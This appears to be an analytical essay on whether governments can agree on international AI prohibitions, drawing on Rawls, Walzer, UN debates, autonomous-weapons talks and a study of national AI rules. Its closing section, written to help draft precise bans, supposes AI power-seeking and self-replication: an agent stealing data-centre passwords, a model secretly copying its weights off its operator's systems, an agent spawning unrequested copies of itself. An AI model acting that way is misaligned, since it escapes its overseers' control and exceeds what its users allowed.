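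A prohibition removes one option and leaves each state free to choose among the rest. If governments ban AI systems that help people make biological weapons, one of them can still spend its AI budget on hospitals and another on policing, and neither has to justify its choice to the other. A positive agreement on what AI should be used for requires governments to share goals and usually to rank them too, because the money, chips and engineers they devote to one goal are not available for another.

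Whatever its values, a state can obey any number of prohibitions on its own conduct at the same time by doing none of the things on the list, but it can pursue only a limited number of goals at once. Two governments that both want AI to improve healthcare and strengthen their armies might still fail to agree because they rank those goals differently. A state with no interest in a particular use of AI also loses nothing by accepting a ban on it, but would have to contribute to a joint effort to promote it.

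### Agreeing on a ban for different reasons

Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, describes how lawyers who disagree on fundamental principles settle cases by agreeing on the result and a fairly narrow explanation for it. When they disagree about something abstract, they look for agreement on something more particular. Similarly, one government might oppose letting software launch nuclear weapons because it thinks only a human may decide to kill, another because it distrusts the software, and a third because it distrusts its rival's software. All three could sign the same ban without agreeing on the reasons for it.

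Stix and Maas (2021) brought the idea into AI policy in *Bridging the Gap*. They recommend such agreements where a disagreement looks intractable and the practical problem is urgent, and they cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a successful example. However, they were trying to reconcile researchers who worry about AI's present harms with those who worry about its long-term dangers. Researchers should find it easier than states to set their differences aside, because they don't pose a military threat to each other.

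How long an agreement of this sort lasts may depend on why the parties support it. *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (Rawls, 1987) distinguishes two cases. In an overlapping consensus, people with opposing religious and philosophical doctrines endorse the same principles of justice, each on moral grounds. A believer might support religious toleration because of a doctrine about faith, and a liberal because of the value of personal autonomy. In a *modus vivendi*, the parties keep to an arrangement only while it serves their interests. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century might have tolerated each other on this basis, but either side would have stopped once it became dominant. Rawls's test is whether a party would still support the arrangement after becoming much stronger.

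Rawls's typical example of a *modus vivendi* is a treaty between two states with conflicting interests. An agreement on AI red lines would probably also be a *modus vivendi*. The Global Call for AI Red Lines appeals to governments by calling cooperation "the most rational form of national self-interest". Rawls was also writing about citizens who share a democratic political tradition, which the American and Chinese governments do not. But a *modus vivendi* could be good enough for some red lines. An engineered pandemic would threaten even the strongest state, so becoming stronger would not give a state much reason to abandon a ban meant to prevent one.

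In philosophy, the idea closest to the campaign's slogan is the moral minimum that Walzer (1994) describes in *Thick and Thin*. Walzer begins with television pictures of people marching in Prague in 1989 with signs that read "Truth" and "Justice". Viewers abroad understood at once that the marchers opposed official lies and arbitrary arrests, though they might have disagreed with the marchers, and with one another, about what a just society would look like. Walzer calls the full morality of a particular society "thick" and the part that outsiders can recognise "thin". When the prophet Isaiah condemns "grinding the face of the poor", we know that this is unjust, even if we are much less certain what treating the poor justly would involve. Walzer expects that a list of standards for all societies would mostly consist of "negative injunctions", such as rules against murder, torture and tyranny.

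This supports the campaign, but Walzer's account also raises two difficulties for it. In a 1985 lecture published in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values, Walzer argued that the nearly universal prohibitions emerged over many years of trial and error. He quoted David Hume's remark that the ban on theft gained force through "repeated experience of the inconvenience of violating it". Governments have little such experience with self-replicating AI, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who signed the Global Call, warns that with AI we may not get the chance to learn from our mistakes. A red line against self-replicating AI therefore has to rest on harm that governments expect rather than harm they have already experienced. Other red lines can build on older prohibitions, as a ban on AI help with bioweapons does.

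The other difficulty is that societies can all forbid murder but disagree about which killings are murders. Rawls similarly argues that agreement on principles is worthless without agreement on how to assess the evidence. A ban on self-replicating AI would achieve little without an agreed test for self-replication.

### When the sets overlap

The claim can be put more formally. Let *W*ᵢ be the set of AI uses that state *i* wants and *R*ᵢ the set that it rejects. No use is in both sets, and some uses may be in neither. With *n* states, there is something for a positive agreement to cover if

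*W*₁ ∩ *W*₂ ∩ … ∩ *W*ₙ ≠ ∅,

and something for a prohibition to cover if

*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂ ∩ … ∩ *R*ₙ ≠ ∅.

These conditions have the same form, so logic alone does not make the second more likely than the first. Suppose each state rejects any given use with probability *r*, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* states reject it is *r*ⁿ. If *r* is one half, this is 12.5% for three states and about one in a million for 20. The same calculation applies to wanting a use, so a large group of states that decide independently will almost never agree to pursue a use or to forbid one.

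Prohibitions become feasible if states have a common reason to reject the same things. Suppose there is a probability *c* that a use threatens a harm that every state fears enough to reject it, and that otherwise they decide independently as before. The chance that all of them reject it is then

*c* + (1 − *c*)*r*ⁿ.

If *c* is 5%, 20 states will all reject about one use in 20, rather than one in a million. But a benefit that every state wanted would make positive agreements more likely in the same way. The campaign therefore has to show that states' fears overlap more than their hopes.

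A catastrophe would arguably frustrate almost any government's goals, because every government needs its country to survive. The political theorist Judith Shklar built a version of liberalism on a similar thought. Kaufmann's *Fear, liberalism of in Judith Shklar* explains that she starts from a *summum malum*, an evil that all of us know and would avoid if we could, instead of an ideal of the highest good. For Shklar this evil was cruelty and the fear it inspires. Governments often inflict cruelty themselves, though, so they may not all share a fear that all people have.

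Governments also need similar beliefs about a danger to share a fear of it. Finke suggests that many signatories of nuclear treaties thought nuclear war would pose an unacceptable risk without the treaties, and notes that governments may believe less strongly in the risks of AI. Finke assumes that governments willing to negotiate limits would be convinced of these risks, partly because leading AI figures from the United States and China have signed a joint warning. They were not speaking for their governments, so the warning is fairly weak evidence of what those governments believe.

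Societies also share some hopes. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on designing AI to help people flourish, rejects the assumption of a global consensus on values as naive, because ideas such as autonomy and family obligation differ so much between societies. But it also lists values that recur across many cultures, including bodily safety and the ability to form relationships. A hope for bodily safety could equally be described as a fear of injury, so whether states share a hope or a fear depends partly on the wording.

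Agreeing on a prohibition is sometimes harder than agreeing on goals. According to *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026), states have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014 and agreed on a series of high-level principles in 2019, but they are still widely divided about what should be prohibited. The formal version predicts this if some of them want the weapons.

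### Three states and eight uses

This example uses three imaginary states. A is a rich democracy and B is an authoritarian rival. Both have advanced AI companies and nuclear weapons. C is a poorer state with neither.

| Use of AI | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors that replace teachers | rejects | indifferent | wants |
| Companions for lonely adults | wants | rejects | indifferent |
| Face recognition in public places | rejects | wants | wants |
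| Social scoring | rejects | wants | rejects |
| Automated decisions on welfare claims | indifferent | wants | wants |
| Autonomous weapons | wants | wants | rejects |
| Help with making bioweapons | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| Control of nuclear launch | rejects | rejects | rejects |

There is no use that all three states want, so they have nothing to put in a positive agreement. But all three reject AI help with bioweapons and AI control of nuclear launch, so they could ban both while still disagreeing about the other six uses.

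The example shows only that parties can agree on prohibitions when they have no common goals. If the table included earthquake warnings, all three would probably want that use, but they would then have to decide who should pay for the sensors.

Now suppose B's generals conclude that a surprise attack could kill the country's leaders before they had time to retaliate, and that an automated launch system would deter such an attack. B now wants AI control of nuclear launch, which it previously rejected, so the overlap shrinks from two prohibitions to one. A and C could still ban it between themselves, but C has no nuclear weapons, and A is unlikely to accept a permanent restriction that does not apply to its rival.

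However, this is too pessimistic about what B would sign. The sets record what each state thinks of using the technology itself, but B also cares about what A does. What matters for a ban is whether B prefers a world in which nobody uses the technology to one in which everybody is free to. Suppose B assigns the following values to the four possible outcomes:

| Who automates nuclear launch | B mainly fears A's system | B mainly fears for its own leaders |
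|---|---|---|
| Only B | 4 | 4 |
| Nobody | 3 | 2 |
| Both A and B | 2 | 3 |
| Only A | 1 | 1 |

If B mainly fears A's system, it would like one of its own but would prefer a ban to both states automating. It would sign if it were confident that A was complying, so verification could make a ban acceptable to B. If B mainly fears for its own leaders, it would prefer both states automating to a ban, and verification would not help. Negotiators would have to address that fear, perhaps by helping B protect its chain of command.

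Even if B signs, it might later leave. If B gained such a lead that A could no longer build a comparable system, ending the ban would realistically mean that only B automated, which is the outcome B values most in both cases. Rawls identified this weakness in a *modus vivendi*. Finke likewise notes that states' incentives when they sign may depend heavily on the gap in AI capabilities between the leader and its nearest rival.

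### Prohibitions that contain positive duties

Many rules can be worded either as prohibitions or as duties. A useful test of whether a rule is really a prohibition is whether somebody could comply by doing nothing. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons easily passes, because a government can comply by leaving its officers in charge. Several of the campaign's other examples are less clear.

One of them is the termination principle, which the campaign's website describes in two ways. In the list of possible red lines, it is a ban on developing AI systems that people cannot immediately shut down if they lose meaningful control. Elsewhere, it is an obligation to shut down any system over which meaningful control can no longer be ensured. A developer can obey the ban by building nothing, but one that does build a system must include a working means of shutdown, so "AI must never be impossible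 to shut down" is also a conditional duty. The obligation to shut a system down goes further, because a developer would break it by doing nothing while a system runs out of control.

The ban on impersonation is similar. It would prohibit AI systems that deceive users into thinking they are talking to a human "without disclosing their AI nature". Companies will continue to offer chatbots, so in practice the ban amounts to a duty to disclose. Stix and Maas mention a Californian law that already requires AI systems to identify themselves. The example on children's safety would explicitly require child-rights impact assessments before anyone deployed an AI system aimed at children.

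A ban on autonomous weapons that lack "meaningful human control" is harder to agree on, because it contains a positive standard. To apply it, states have to agree on how much a human must know and decide before a weapon fires. Governments that value speed in combat will set this lower than governments that place more weight on human judgement, so states that disagree about goals will also disagree about what the ban covers. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, separates agreements on abstract formulas, such as freedom of speech, from agreements on particular practices. Abstract formulas help people write constitutions, where courts can work out the meaning later, but a political agreement on AI would probably have no court to do that.

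Prohibitions on AI behaviour nearly always impose duties. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, which supports such prohibitions, words its examples as requirements. They start with "requiring AI systems, by design", for instance to refuse all requests for help with biological weapons. The burden of proof would fall on developers, so any developer that wants to sell a model would have to test and document it, and regulators would have to agree on what counts as proof.

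To enforce such bans on companies, governments would have to pass laws, hire inspectors and punish offenders, all of which cost money. A state's ability to obey any number of prohibitions at once is therefore a full advantage only when the prohibitions cover its own conduct, such as nuclear launch.

But states can accept a duty to act without agreeing on goals. For example, governments can all require an off switch without agreeing on what the system should do while it is on. Most of these hidden duties make a prohibition more expensive and more technical but do not affect states' goals. "Meaningful human control" is the main exception among the examples here, because states cannot apply it without sharing some view of the value of human judgement.

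### What a list of prohibitions leaves out

A list of bans does not determine who benefits from AI or who controls it, and many poorer states care about this more than anything on the list. The UN secretary-general warned that the divide in AI could become "a development gap, a security gap, and a sovereignty gap", according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. In the UN's account of the same speech, he called public support for AI capacity in developing countries "a rounding error" beside private investment. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who signed the Global Call, told UN News (2026) that the world lacks good ways to ensure that everyone shares in AI's benefits. In the example, the two bans would make C safer but would not help it get the tutors it wants.

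Supporters can reply that red lines were never meant to do everything. Their post on the OECD site calls them "not a complete solution", and governments could negotiate about benefits at the same time. But C might do better to bargain over both together, and to sign the bans only in return for access to computing power or training. It probably has little leverage, because it could not build the forbidden systems anyway, and it will have even less after signing.

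Another objection is that a lowest common denominator may leave out the gravest risks. The organisers use this phrase to argue that red lines are feasible. But each additional state can only remove items from the overlap. A state will also tend to veto bans on things it wants to do, so the final list may consist largely of things that nobody was planning. Mass surveillance could be left out for this reason. The campaign gives it as an example of a red line, yet it is missing from the six areas of concern that the organisers say came up at every one of their workshops. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a study of AI rules in 20 middle powers, points out this omission. Authoritarian governments would not be the only obstacle. Gizmodo's article mentions reports that some American intelligence officials were annoyed with AI companies for refusing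 to let them use the companies' tools for domestic surveillance.

This objection is weaker than it looks for the largest risks. The harms most likely to be on every government's list are those no government could escape. These include some of the worst, such as engineered pandemics and a loss of control over AI, which are both among the six areas. The objection is much stronger for harms that governments inflict on their own people, because the sets in the formal version belong to governments, not citizens. States could partly make up for this by agreeing on longer lists in smaller groups. In the example, A and C both reject social scoring and could ban it without B, but this would not help people living in B.

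Finally, whatever is not on the list may look approved. A company that sells surveillance software could point out that governments had met to decide what AI must never do and had not prohibited its product. This worry is greater because the list would be short. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that developers should train AI models mainly on what they must not do, and predicts that with enough constraints almost any remaining response would be acceptable. Two or even ten red lines would be too few to make almost everything else acceptable.

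When Walzer writes of the moral minimum that "once it is there, the rest is free", he means that people who have agreed on the minimum are free to keep arguing for their own larger moral views, including the view that something else is wrong. This does not support the objection. Governments could state in the agreement that they do not approve of a use merely because they have not banned it. That should be enough for a use nobody had raised. It would be less convincing if negotiators had discussed a ban on mass surveillance and then dropped it, because the vendors could cite the negotiations.

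## Whether governments agree on prohibitions more easily

Governments have now signed, or refused to sign, enough texts on AI to give a rough and partial answer to whether their fears overlap more than their hopes. A clean test would offer the same governments a prohibition and a shared goal that were equally precise and equally binding, but nobody has run one. The texts that set shared goals are mostly vague and non-binding, while the longest attempt at a prohibition, on autonomous weapons, aims at a treaty. Some of the difference in how they have fared is therefore unrelated to whether they prohibit something or set a goal.

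### Limits that governments have endorsed

The UN Security Council held a high-level debate on AI on 24 September 2025, two days after the launch of the Global Call. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked for a legally binding ban on lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control, and said humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister wanted to prohibit military uses of AI that lack meaningful human control. China's representative supported a central role for the UN in governing AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the United States "totally" rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI.

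Kratsios was objecting to institutions rather than to any particular limit. The day before, Donald Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, with the help of an AI verification system. A government can evidently reject global governance of AI and still want other states to obey a specific ban. This somewhat supports the campaign, although the convention is half a century old and limits AI only indirectly.

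Speeches in an open debate are weak evidence of agreement, because a minister can call for human control without accepting anyone else's definition of it. Guterres was still making the same requests 14 months later. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he told the Council on 24 November 2026 that states should urgently start negotiating a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, and that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons.

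UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence is better evidence, because governments adopted an actual text. In 2021 all 193 UNESCO members accepted its statement that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, written by supporters of the campaign, cites this as an explicit call for prohibition. The members included China, which runs a very large network of surveillance cameras, but not the United States, which had left UNESCO at the end of 2018 and returned only in 2023.

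But the sentence is a small part of a long document about what governments *should* do with AI in education, health, the environment and other fields. The same 193 governments accepted all of that, so the Recommendation does not show that prohibitions are easier to agree on. It also does not define "mass surveillance", so a government that films its citizens through millions of cameras can call this crime prevention.

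The campaign's organisers report that six areas of concern recurred across their workshops: mass manipulation, children's safety, loss of control, help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber capabilities and lethal autonomous weapons. The Seventh Athens Roundtable, a meeting convened by The Future Society, produced a similar list that also included human rights and justice, and AI control of critical infrastructure. However, the organisers chose the workshop participants. People who accept an invitation to discuss red lines probably have similar worries, and their agreement does not commit any government. Both lists include lethal autonomous weapons, but governments have failed to agree on a ban on them for more than a decade.

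Supporters can also point to a positive agreement that the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on making AI inclusive and sustainable. US Vice-President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address the harder questions about national security.

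These refusals support the campaign less than they seem to. Neither government said it opposed inclusive or sustainable AI. The United Kingdom wanted a more specific text with more about security, so it might well have preferred a short list of prohibitions. But Vance's complaint about regulation would apply to a prohibition on AI developers at least as strongly as to a statement of goals.

### General texts that passed by consensus

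The United States had been much more enthusiastic a year earlier. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted, without a vote, an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. More than 120 countries, including China, co-sponsored it. In July the Assembly adopted, also without a vote, a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, which the United States co-sponsored. Both resolutions left out military AI.

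In 2019, 42 governments endorsed the OECD's AI principles, which cover inclusive growth, human rights, transparency, safety and accountability. A month later the G20, which includes China and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from them.

This fits poorly with Segerie's slogan, which assumes that nations disagree about what they want from AI. They agree on the general goals of making AI safe, trustworthy and good for development, but disagree when they have to rank these goals or pay for them. The positive agreements that passed required them to do neither.

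The American resolution contains something close to a prohibition. It calls on states not to use, or to stop using, AI systems that cannot operate within human rights law or that pose "undue risks" to human rights. Any government can vote for this, since each decides for itself which risks are undue. Like the UNESCO sentence on mass surveillance, it suggests that governments will accept a loosely worded prohibition as readily as a goal.

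These texts may have been easy to agree on because they are non-binding, but the only binding international treaty on AI is also a general one. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* notes that the Council of Europe's Framework Convention covers AI systems at large and contains nothing on loss of control or on help with weapons of mass destruction. General duties have therefore reached treaty form before any of the campaign's gravest prohibitions. A single treaty is limited evidence, though, especially since neither China nor Russia helped negotiate it.

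General texts can also fail to win consensus, for reasons that have little to do with what AI is for. On 25 November 2026 a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The draft endorses the UN as a forum for talks on how civilian AI can serve development. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the draft tried to influence a separate UN process before its substantive discussions had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described their objections as mainly procedural. Procedural objections can presumably divide governments over a list of red lines too.

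### More than a decade of talks on autonomous weapons

The prohibition governments have discussed most is on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. They have discussed it since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. The parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal.

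In 2023 states gave a group of government experts a mandate to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The experts were to write down what an agreement might contain while leaving open whether it would be binding. The group's Dutch chair produced a draft and revised it from session to session. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that Brazil told the group in September 2025, on behalf of 42 countries, that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 states took this view.

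On 5 September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defined lethal autonomous weapons. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called the text a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The agreement required concessions, and Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, described the experts' report as heavily watered down.

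In the General Assembly, where a majority is enough, resolutions on autonomous weapons have passed by wide margins. In November 2024 its disarmament committee passed one by 161 votes to three, with 13 abstentions. In November 2025 the vote was 156 to five, with eight abstentions, and the United States, which had supported the earlier resolution, joined Russia in voting against. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted in favour, according to Løvold's (2026) *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* and Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

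These majorities overstate the support for a ban. The 2024 and 2025 resolutions called for more talks and did not prohibit anything. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition campaigning for a treaty, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). At least 65 of the 163 governments that voted yes in October are therefore not on the coalition's list, and a government could be on it without supporting a binding instrument.

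The governments that object have the most to give up. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* lists the United States, Russia and Israel, all big arms producers, as opponents of binding rules. The United States prefers voluntary norms. Russia argues that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, and that any discussion has to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Most participating governments reply that those laws were not designed for automated targeting decisions. China is harder to classify, because it has said it supports a ban but defines the forbidden weapons so narrowly that few real ones would qualify.

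The convention's Seventh Review Conference took up the issue in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, offered a slower schedule of 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028. In a video message, Guterres asked the delegates for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*).

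Løvold describes how the proposal shrank over the final days. Russia had blocked the agenda on the Monday. By Thursday evening, delegates had put all the operative parts of Schialer's text in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday somebody proposed a "framework protocol", although nobody seemed to know what this was. The supporters of a treaty then gave way, first to an instrument with a "presumption" that it would be a protocol, and then to one with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text was only a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both had been removed by half past three.

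The conference instead told the experts to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and postponed deciding whether it would be binding until after the drafting. The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. One diplomat told Reuters that a protocol "remains a possibility".

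At two in the morning, after the supporters of a treaty had given up any assurance that the instrument would be binding, Russia still refused to accept a reference to prohibitions. It therefore objected partly to the content of the agreement, not only to its legal force. This weakens the view that a political agreement will succeed where a treaty cannot. The American position is more encouraging, because a government that prefers voluntary norms might accept a non-binding text, but it would still have to accept a prohibition in it.

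The consensus rule explains some of the failure. The parties might well have adopted a mandate if a two-thirds vote had been enough, and Løvold suggests that states serious about the problem will now have to go elsewhere. But a treaty made elsewhere would not bind the states that stayed out, which would probably include the largest producers. Consensus can still produce prohibitions, as it did in 1995, when the same convention adopted a protocol banning laser weapons designed to blind people permanently.

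### What twenty governments have prohibited at home

The great powers have unusual interests, so this section also considers governments with less at stake. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, published in August 2026, covers 20 jurisdictions that host no frontier AI developer, including Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, its researchers searched each jurisdiction's laws, official guidance, strategies and bills for provisions on general-purpose AI. They kept 101 documents, coded each relevant provision by its legal force and whom it applied to, and recorded where a completed search found nothing. Outside experts checked the results. The researchers left out defence and national security because governments often do not publish those rules.

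Of the 127 prohibitions found, 90 forbid a use of AI, 24 forbid a capability, and 13 forbid a harmful outcome. A capability is something a system can do regardless of its use, so prohibiting one is close to prohibiting a behaviour.

| | Bans on uses | Bans on capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Number found | 90 | 24 |
| Share in binding law | about half | about a fifth |
| Share that name a means of detecting breaches | about half | about two-fifths |

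These shares imply that about 50 of the 114 bans on uses and capabilities are binding. The capability bans are rarer and weaker than the use bans. The United Arab Emirates, Australia and India account for 19 of the 24 capability bans, and mostly say that people "should" avoid something. This matters for the campaign because its most urgent examples concern what AI systems can do.

The prohibitions provide poorly for detecting breaches. Of the 127, 56% do not indicate who would notice a breach. More than half of the rest leave the regulated party to monitor itself, and only about eight prohibitions assign monitoring to anyone else. Absolute bans, the form closest to a red line, are especially weak here, since 27 of the 39 specify no means of detection. None of the 127 sets a capability threshold at which it takes effect.

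The bans also miss most of the gravest dangers. Only one addresses help with weapons of mass destruction and none addresses offensive cyber capabilities, although the defence rules that the researchers excluded may contain such bans. More provisions address loss of control, but nearly three-quarters of them come from the Emirates, and governments word them in incompatible ways. Emirati ethics documents forbid AI to hurt or deceive humans autonomously. New South Wales asks for limits on self-replication and a working kill switch. India wants humans to approve critical actions, and under the EU's code of practice developers promise not to proceed in certain circumstances. The researchers concluded that national practice largely could not provide the basis for an international agreement on red lines. One of them works for The Future Society, and Segerie helped to verify the findings, so hostility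 to the campaign is unlikely to explain the conclusion.

However, some of the study's other figures are better for the campaign than this conclusion suggests. The researchers also looked for duties to assess risks, test models and report serious incidents. Eighteen of the 20 jurisdictions had at least a ban or a duty to monitor for serious incidents, if one counts a bill in Chile, compared with 16 that had a provision on testing and 16 that had one on assessing risks. Peru and Switzerland had only prohibitions. The difference was larger in binding law, which contained roughly 50 of the prohibitions but only six of the 136 provisions on testing. When these governments made binding rules about general-purpose AI, they seem to have found it easier to forbid something than to require somebody to check a model.

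One explanation is that legislatures could build on existing law. Bans were most common where criminal law or online safety law could be extended to AI. A legislature that had long prohibited sexual images of children, for example, only had to extend the offence to images made by AI. There was no similar law to extend for testing models for dangerous capabilities. The pattern therefore favours old prohibitions applied to new tools, as Walzer's account would predict, but it is little evidence about a new prohibition such as one on self-replication. The study also compares prohibitions with other ways of limiting risk, rather than with agreements on what AI is for.

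Governments may agree about severe risks even if they have not passed national bans. Peru's government, for example, could easily support an international ban on self-replicating systems without having passed a national one, because a Peruvian law would not stop an American or Chinese company from building such a system in its own country.

The study leaves out the United States and China, but the campaign's supporters list some prohibitions in both. Several American states have restricted AI that manipulates children, or the creation of unlawful deepfakes. In China, providers of generative AI have to show that their models will not produce forbidden content on sensitive topics. Both countries are willing to impose prohibitions, but China's rule against political content its government dislikes offers little basis for an agreement with the United States.

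### Vague bans, and bans on what some states want

The record is easier to explain by how precise the text is and whether any powerful government wants what it would forbid than by whether the text sets a prohibition or a goal.

| | No powerful government openly wants it | Some powerful governments use it or are building it |
|---|---|---|
| Vague ban | AI that poses "undue risks" to human rights: adopted without a vote in 2024 | Mass surveillance: adopted by all UNESCO members in 2021 |
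| Precise ban | Blinding laser weapons: protocol adopted in 1995 | Autonomous weapons: no treaty after more than a decade of talks |

The pattern is plausible, although four cases do not prove a rule and the precise bans were also the ones meant to be binding. Governments accept vague bans whether or not they are doing what the ban covers, because they can interpret the wording to suit themselves. Their agreement to a vague ban is therefore very little evidence that they would accept a precise one. The same applies to goals, which is why the General Assembly could agree on trustworthy AI but would struggle to agree on who should pay for it.

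If this is right, a campaign for precise red lines should expect very different results across prohibitions, even within its own six areas. A ban on AI help with biological weapons is the most promising, since no government openly claims a right to such weapons. Protecting children also has no open opponents, at least in principle. Offensive cyber capabilities look much more like autonomous weapons, because the major military powers have units whose job is to break into other countries' networks. Mass manipulation is similar wherever governments run influence campaigns abroad.

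It is harder to tell whether governments would easily agree to prohibit loss of control. No government wants to lose control of an AI system, but many want systems that can act for long periods without supervision, and companies want AI that can help to build better AI. Governments could easily sign a ban on "losing control", but it would be nearly useless, and a ban precise enough to prevent loss of control might have to forbid some of what governments and companies are paying for. It might then meet the same resistance as a ban on autonomous weapons.

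The answers can also change while diplomats talk. Few armies had much experience with autonomous weapons when the discussions began in 2014. In November 2026, Deen reported their growing deployment in Ukraine, Lebanon, Iran and elsewhere, and a state that relies on a weapon in wartime has a reason to resist a ban on it. This favors agreeing on precise prohibitions early, before any government has found a use for what they would forbid. But governments have the least experience of the harm at that stage, so they also have less reason to hurry.

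## How precisely a prohibition must be worded

Governments accept vague bans more readily than precise ones. The organisers of the Global Call avoided the problem of wording by asking for red lines without choosing any. In the autumn of 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where people discuss AI risks, criticised this decision in a long exchange with Segerie.

### The dispute between Habryka and Segerie

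Habryka said he read through the campaign's website expecting to reach a red line at any moment, but never found one. He thought the letter amounted to asking governments to govern AI well by the end of 2026. He granted that this conveyed some sense of priority, but almost everybody favours good governance.

The examples in the FAQ did not change Habryka's mind. He thinks a red line is a recognisable threshold that triggers drastic action when crossed, and almost none of the examples has such a threshold. Governments already use AI for mass surveillance, and people already use it to impersonate humans. Models get steadily better at the skills needed for self-replication, with no obvious point at which to stop them. To show how little the format rules out, he invented three bad red lines in the same style, which would ban AI systems that threaten the jobs of a substantial fraction of the population,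 communicate anything inaccurate, or take water from communities short of it. He could not tell how these differed from the campaign's examples.

Segerie answered that the letter is far from generic because it names the risks it is about. This is only partly convincing, because the letter's list includes mass unemployment and widespread disinformation as well as engineered pandemics, so two of Habryka's three parodies address dangers the letter lists. Someone who signed out of concern about unemployment may want quite different prohibitions from someone worried about losing control of AI. Habryka expected conflict later, when signatories discovered that they had approved different things.

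Segerie mainly defended the vagueness as deliberate and temporary. He said that naming a specific line would probably have made the project fail, and that even the core team was unsure about the wording. He thought some versions would have done more harm than good. He saw the letter as a first step towards the negotiations that would have to settle the exact words. The organisers also left out the word "extinction" because they believed most of the heads of state and organisations would not have signed, so they wrote about losing meaningful human control instead.

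This is a reasonable defence of an open letter, which needs signatures and which nobody can breach. It is less reassuring about the political agreement that is supposed to follow. If a small team with similar worries could not settle the wording, governments with opposing interests will find it much harder.

Segerie also argued that a threshold can be arbitrary and still work. Nuclear and aviation regulators accept a small annual chance of catastrophe, which he put at one in 10,000. They could have chosen a figure ten times higher or lower, but this one gives everybody the same limit to work to.

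The number that sets a limit can be arbitrary, but it is only useful on an agreed scale. A speed limit of 50 works because the driver and the police officer both know what speed is. Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of an accident from the failure records of pumps and valves. For manipulation or loss of control, nobody has yet agreed on what to measure, and agreeing on that is harder than choosing where to set the limit.

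### Narrowing the grey area

In *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, supporters of the campaign propose a method for writing definitions. Policymakers, regulators and experts first describe what behaviour is definitely acceptable and what is definitely unacceptable. They then work through specific cases in the grey area until the remaining ambiguity is negligible.

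The supporters give a ban on "power-seeking" by an AI system as a difficult example. They ask whether it would cover a persuasive answer, or a system that acquires more computing power for a harmless task set by its user. They tentatively define power-seeking as any action that leaves the system substantially more able to achieve goals in future. This definition would cover an agent that steals the passwords to a data centre. It might also cover one that downloads useful software, depending on how one reads "substantially". The supporters suggest that a list of special cases could help, but it would have to be long.

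They expect self-replication to be easier, because it involves identifiable actions and outcomes. The campaign's line only concerns replication "without explicit human authorization". One reader of the campaign's announcement objected that a ban would cover evolutionary algorithms, which have been used harmlessly for decades. These programs generate many candidate solutions to a problem, copy the better ones with small random changes, and repeat. An engineer who starts one has authorised the copying, so the line doesn't cover it. The copies also stay inside the computer memory the engineer set aside for them.

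The rule clearly allows evolutionary algorithms and clearly forbids a model from secretly copying its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, to a computer its operator does not control. A harder case is an agent that starts 50 more copies of itself on a user's cloud account after the user tells it to finish a job quickly. The user authorised the job and is paying for the account, but never mentioned copies. Negotiators could resolve this by requiring the authorisation to mention copying and set a maximum number of copies.

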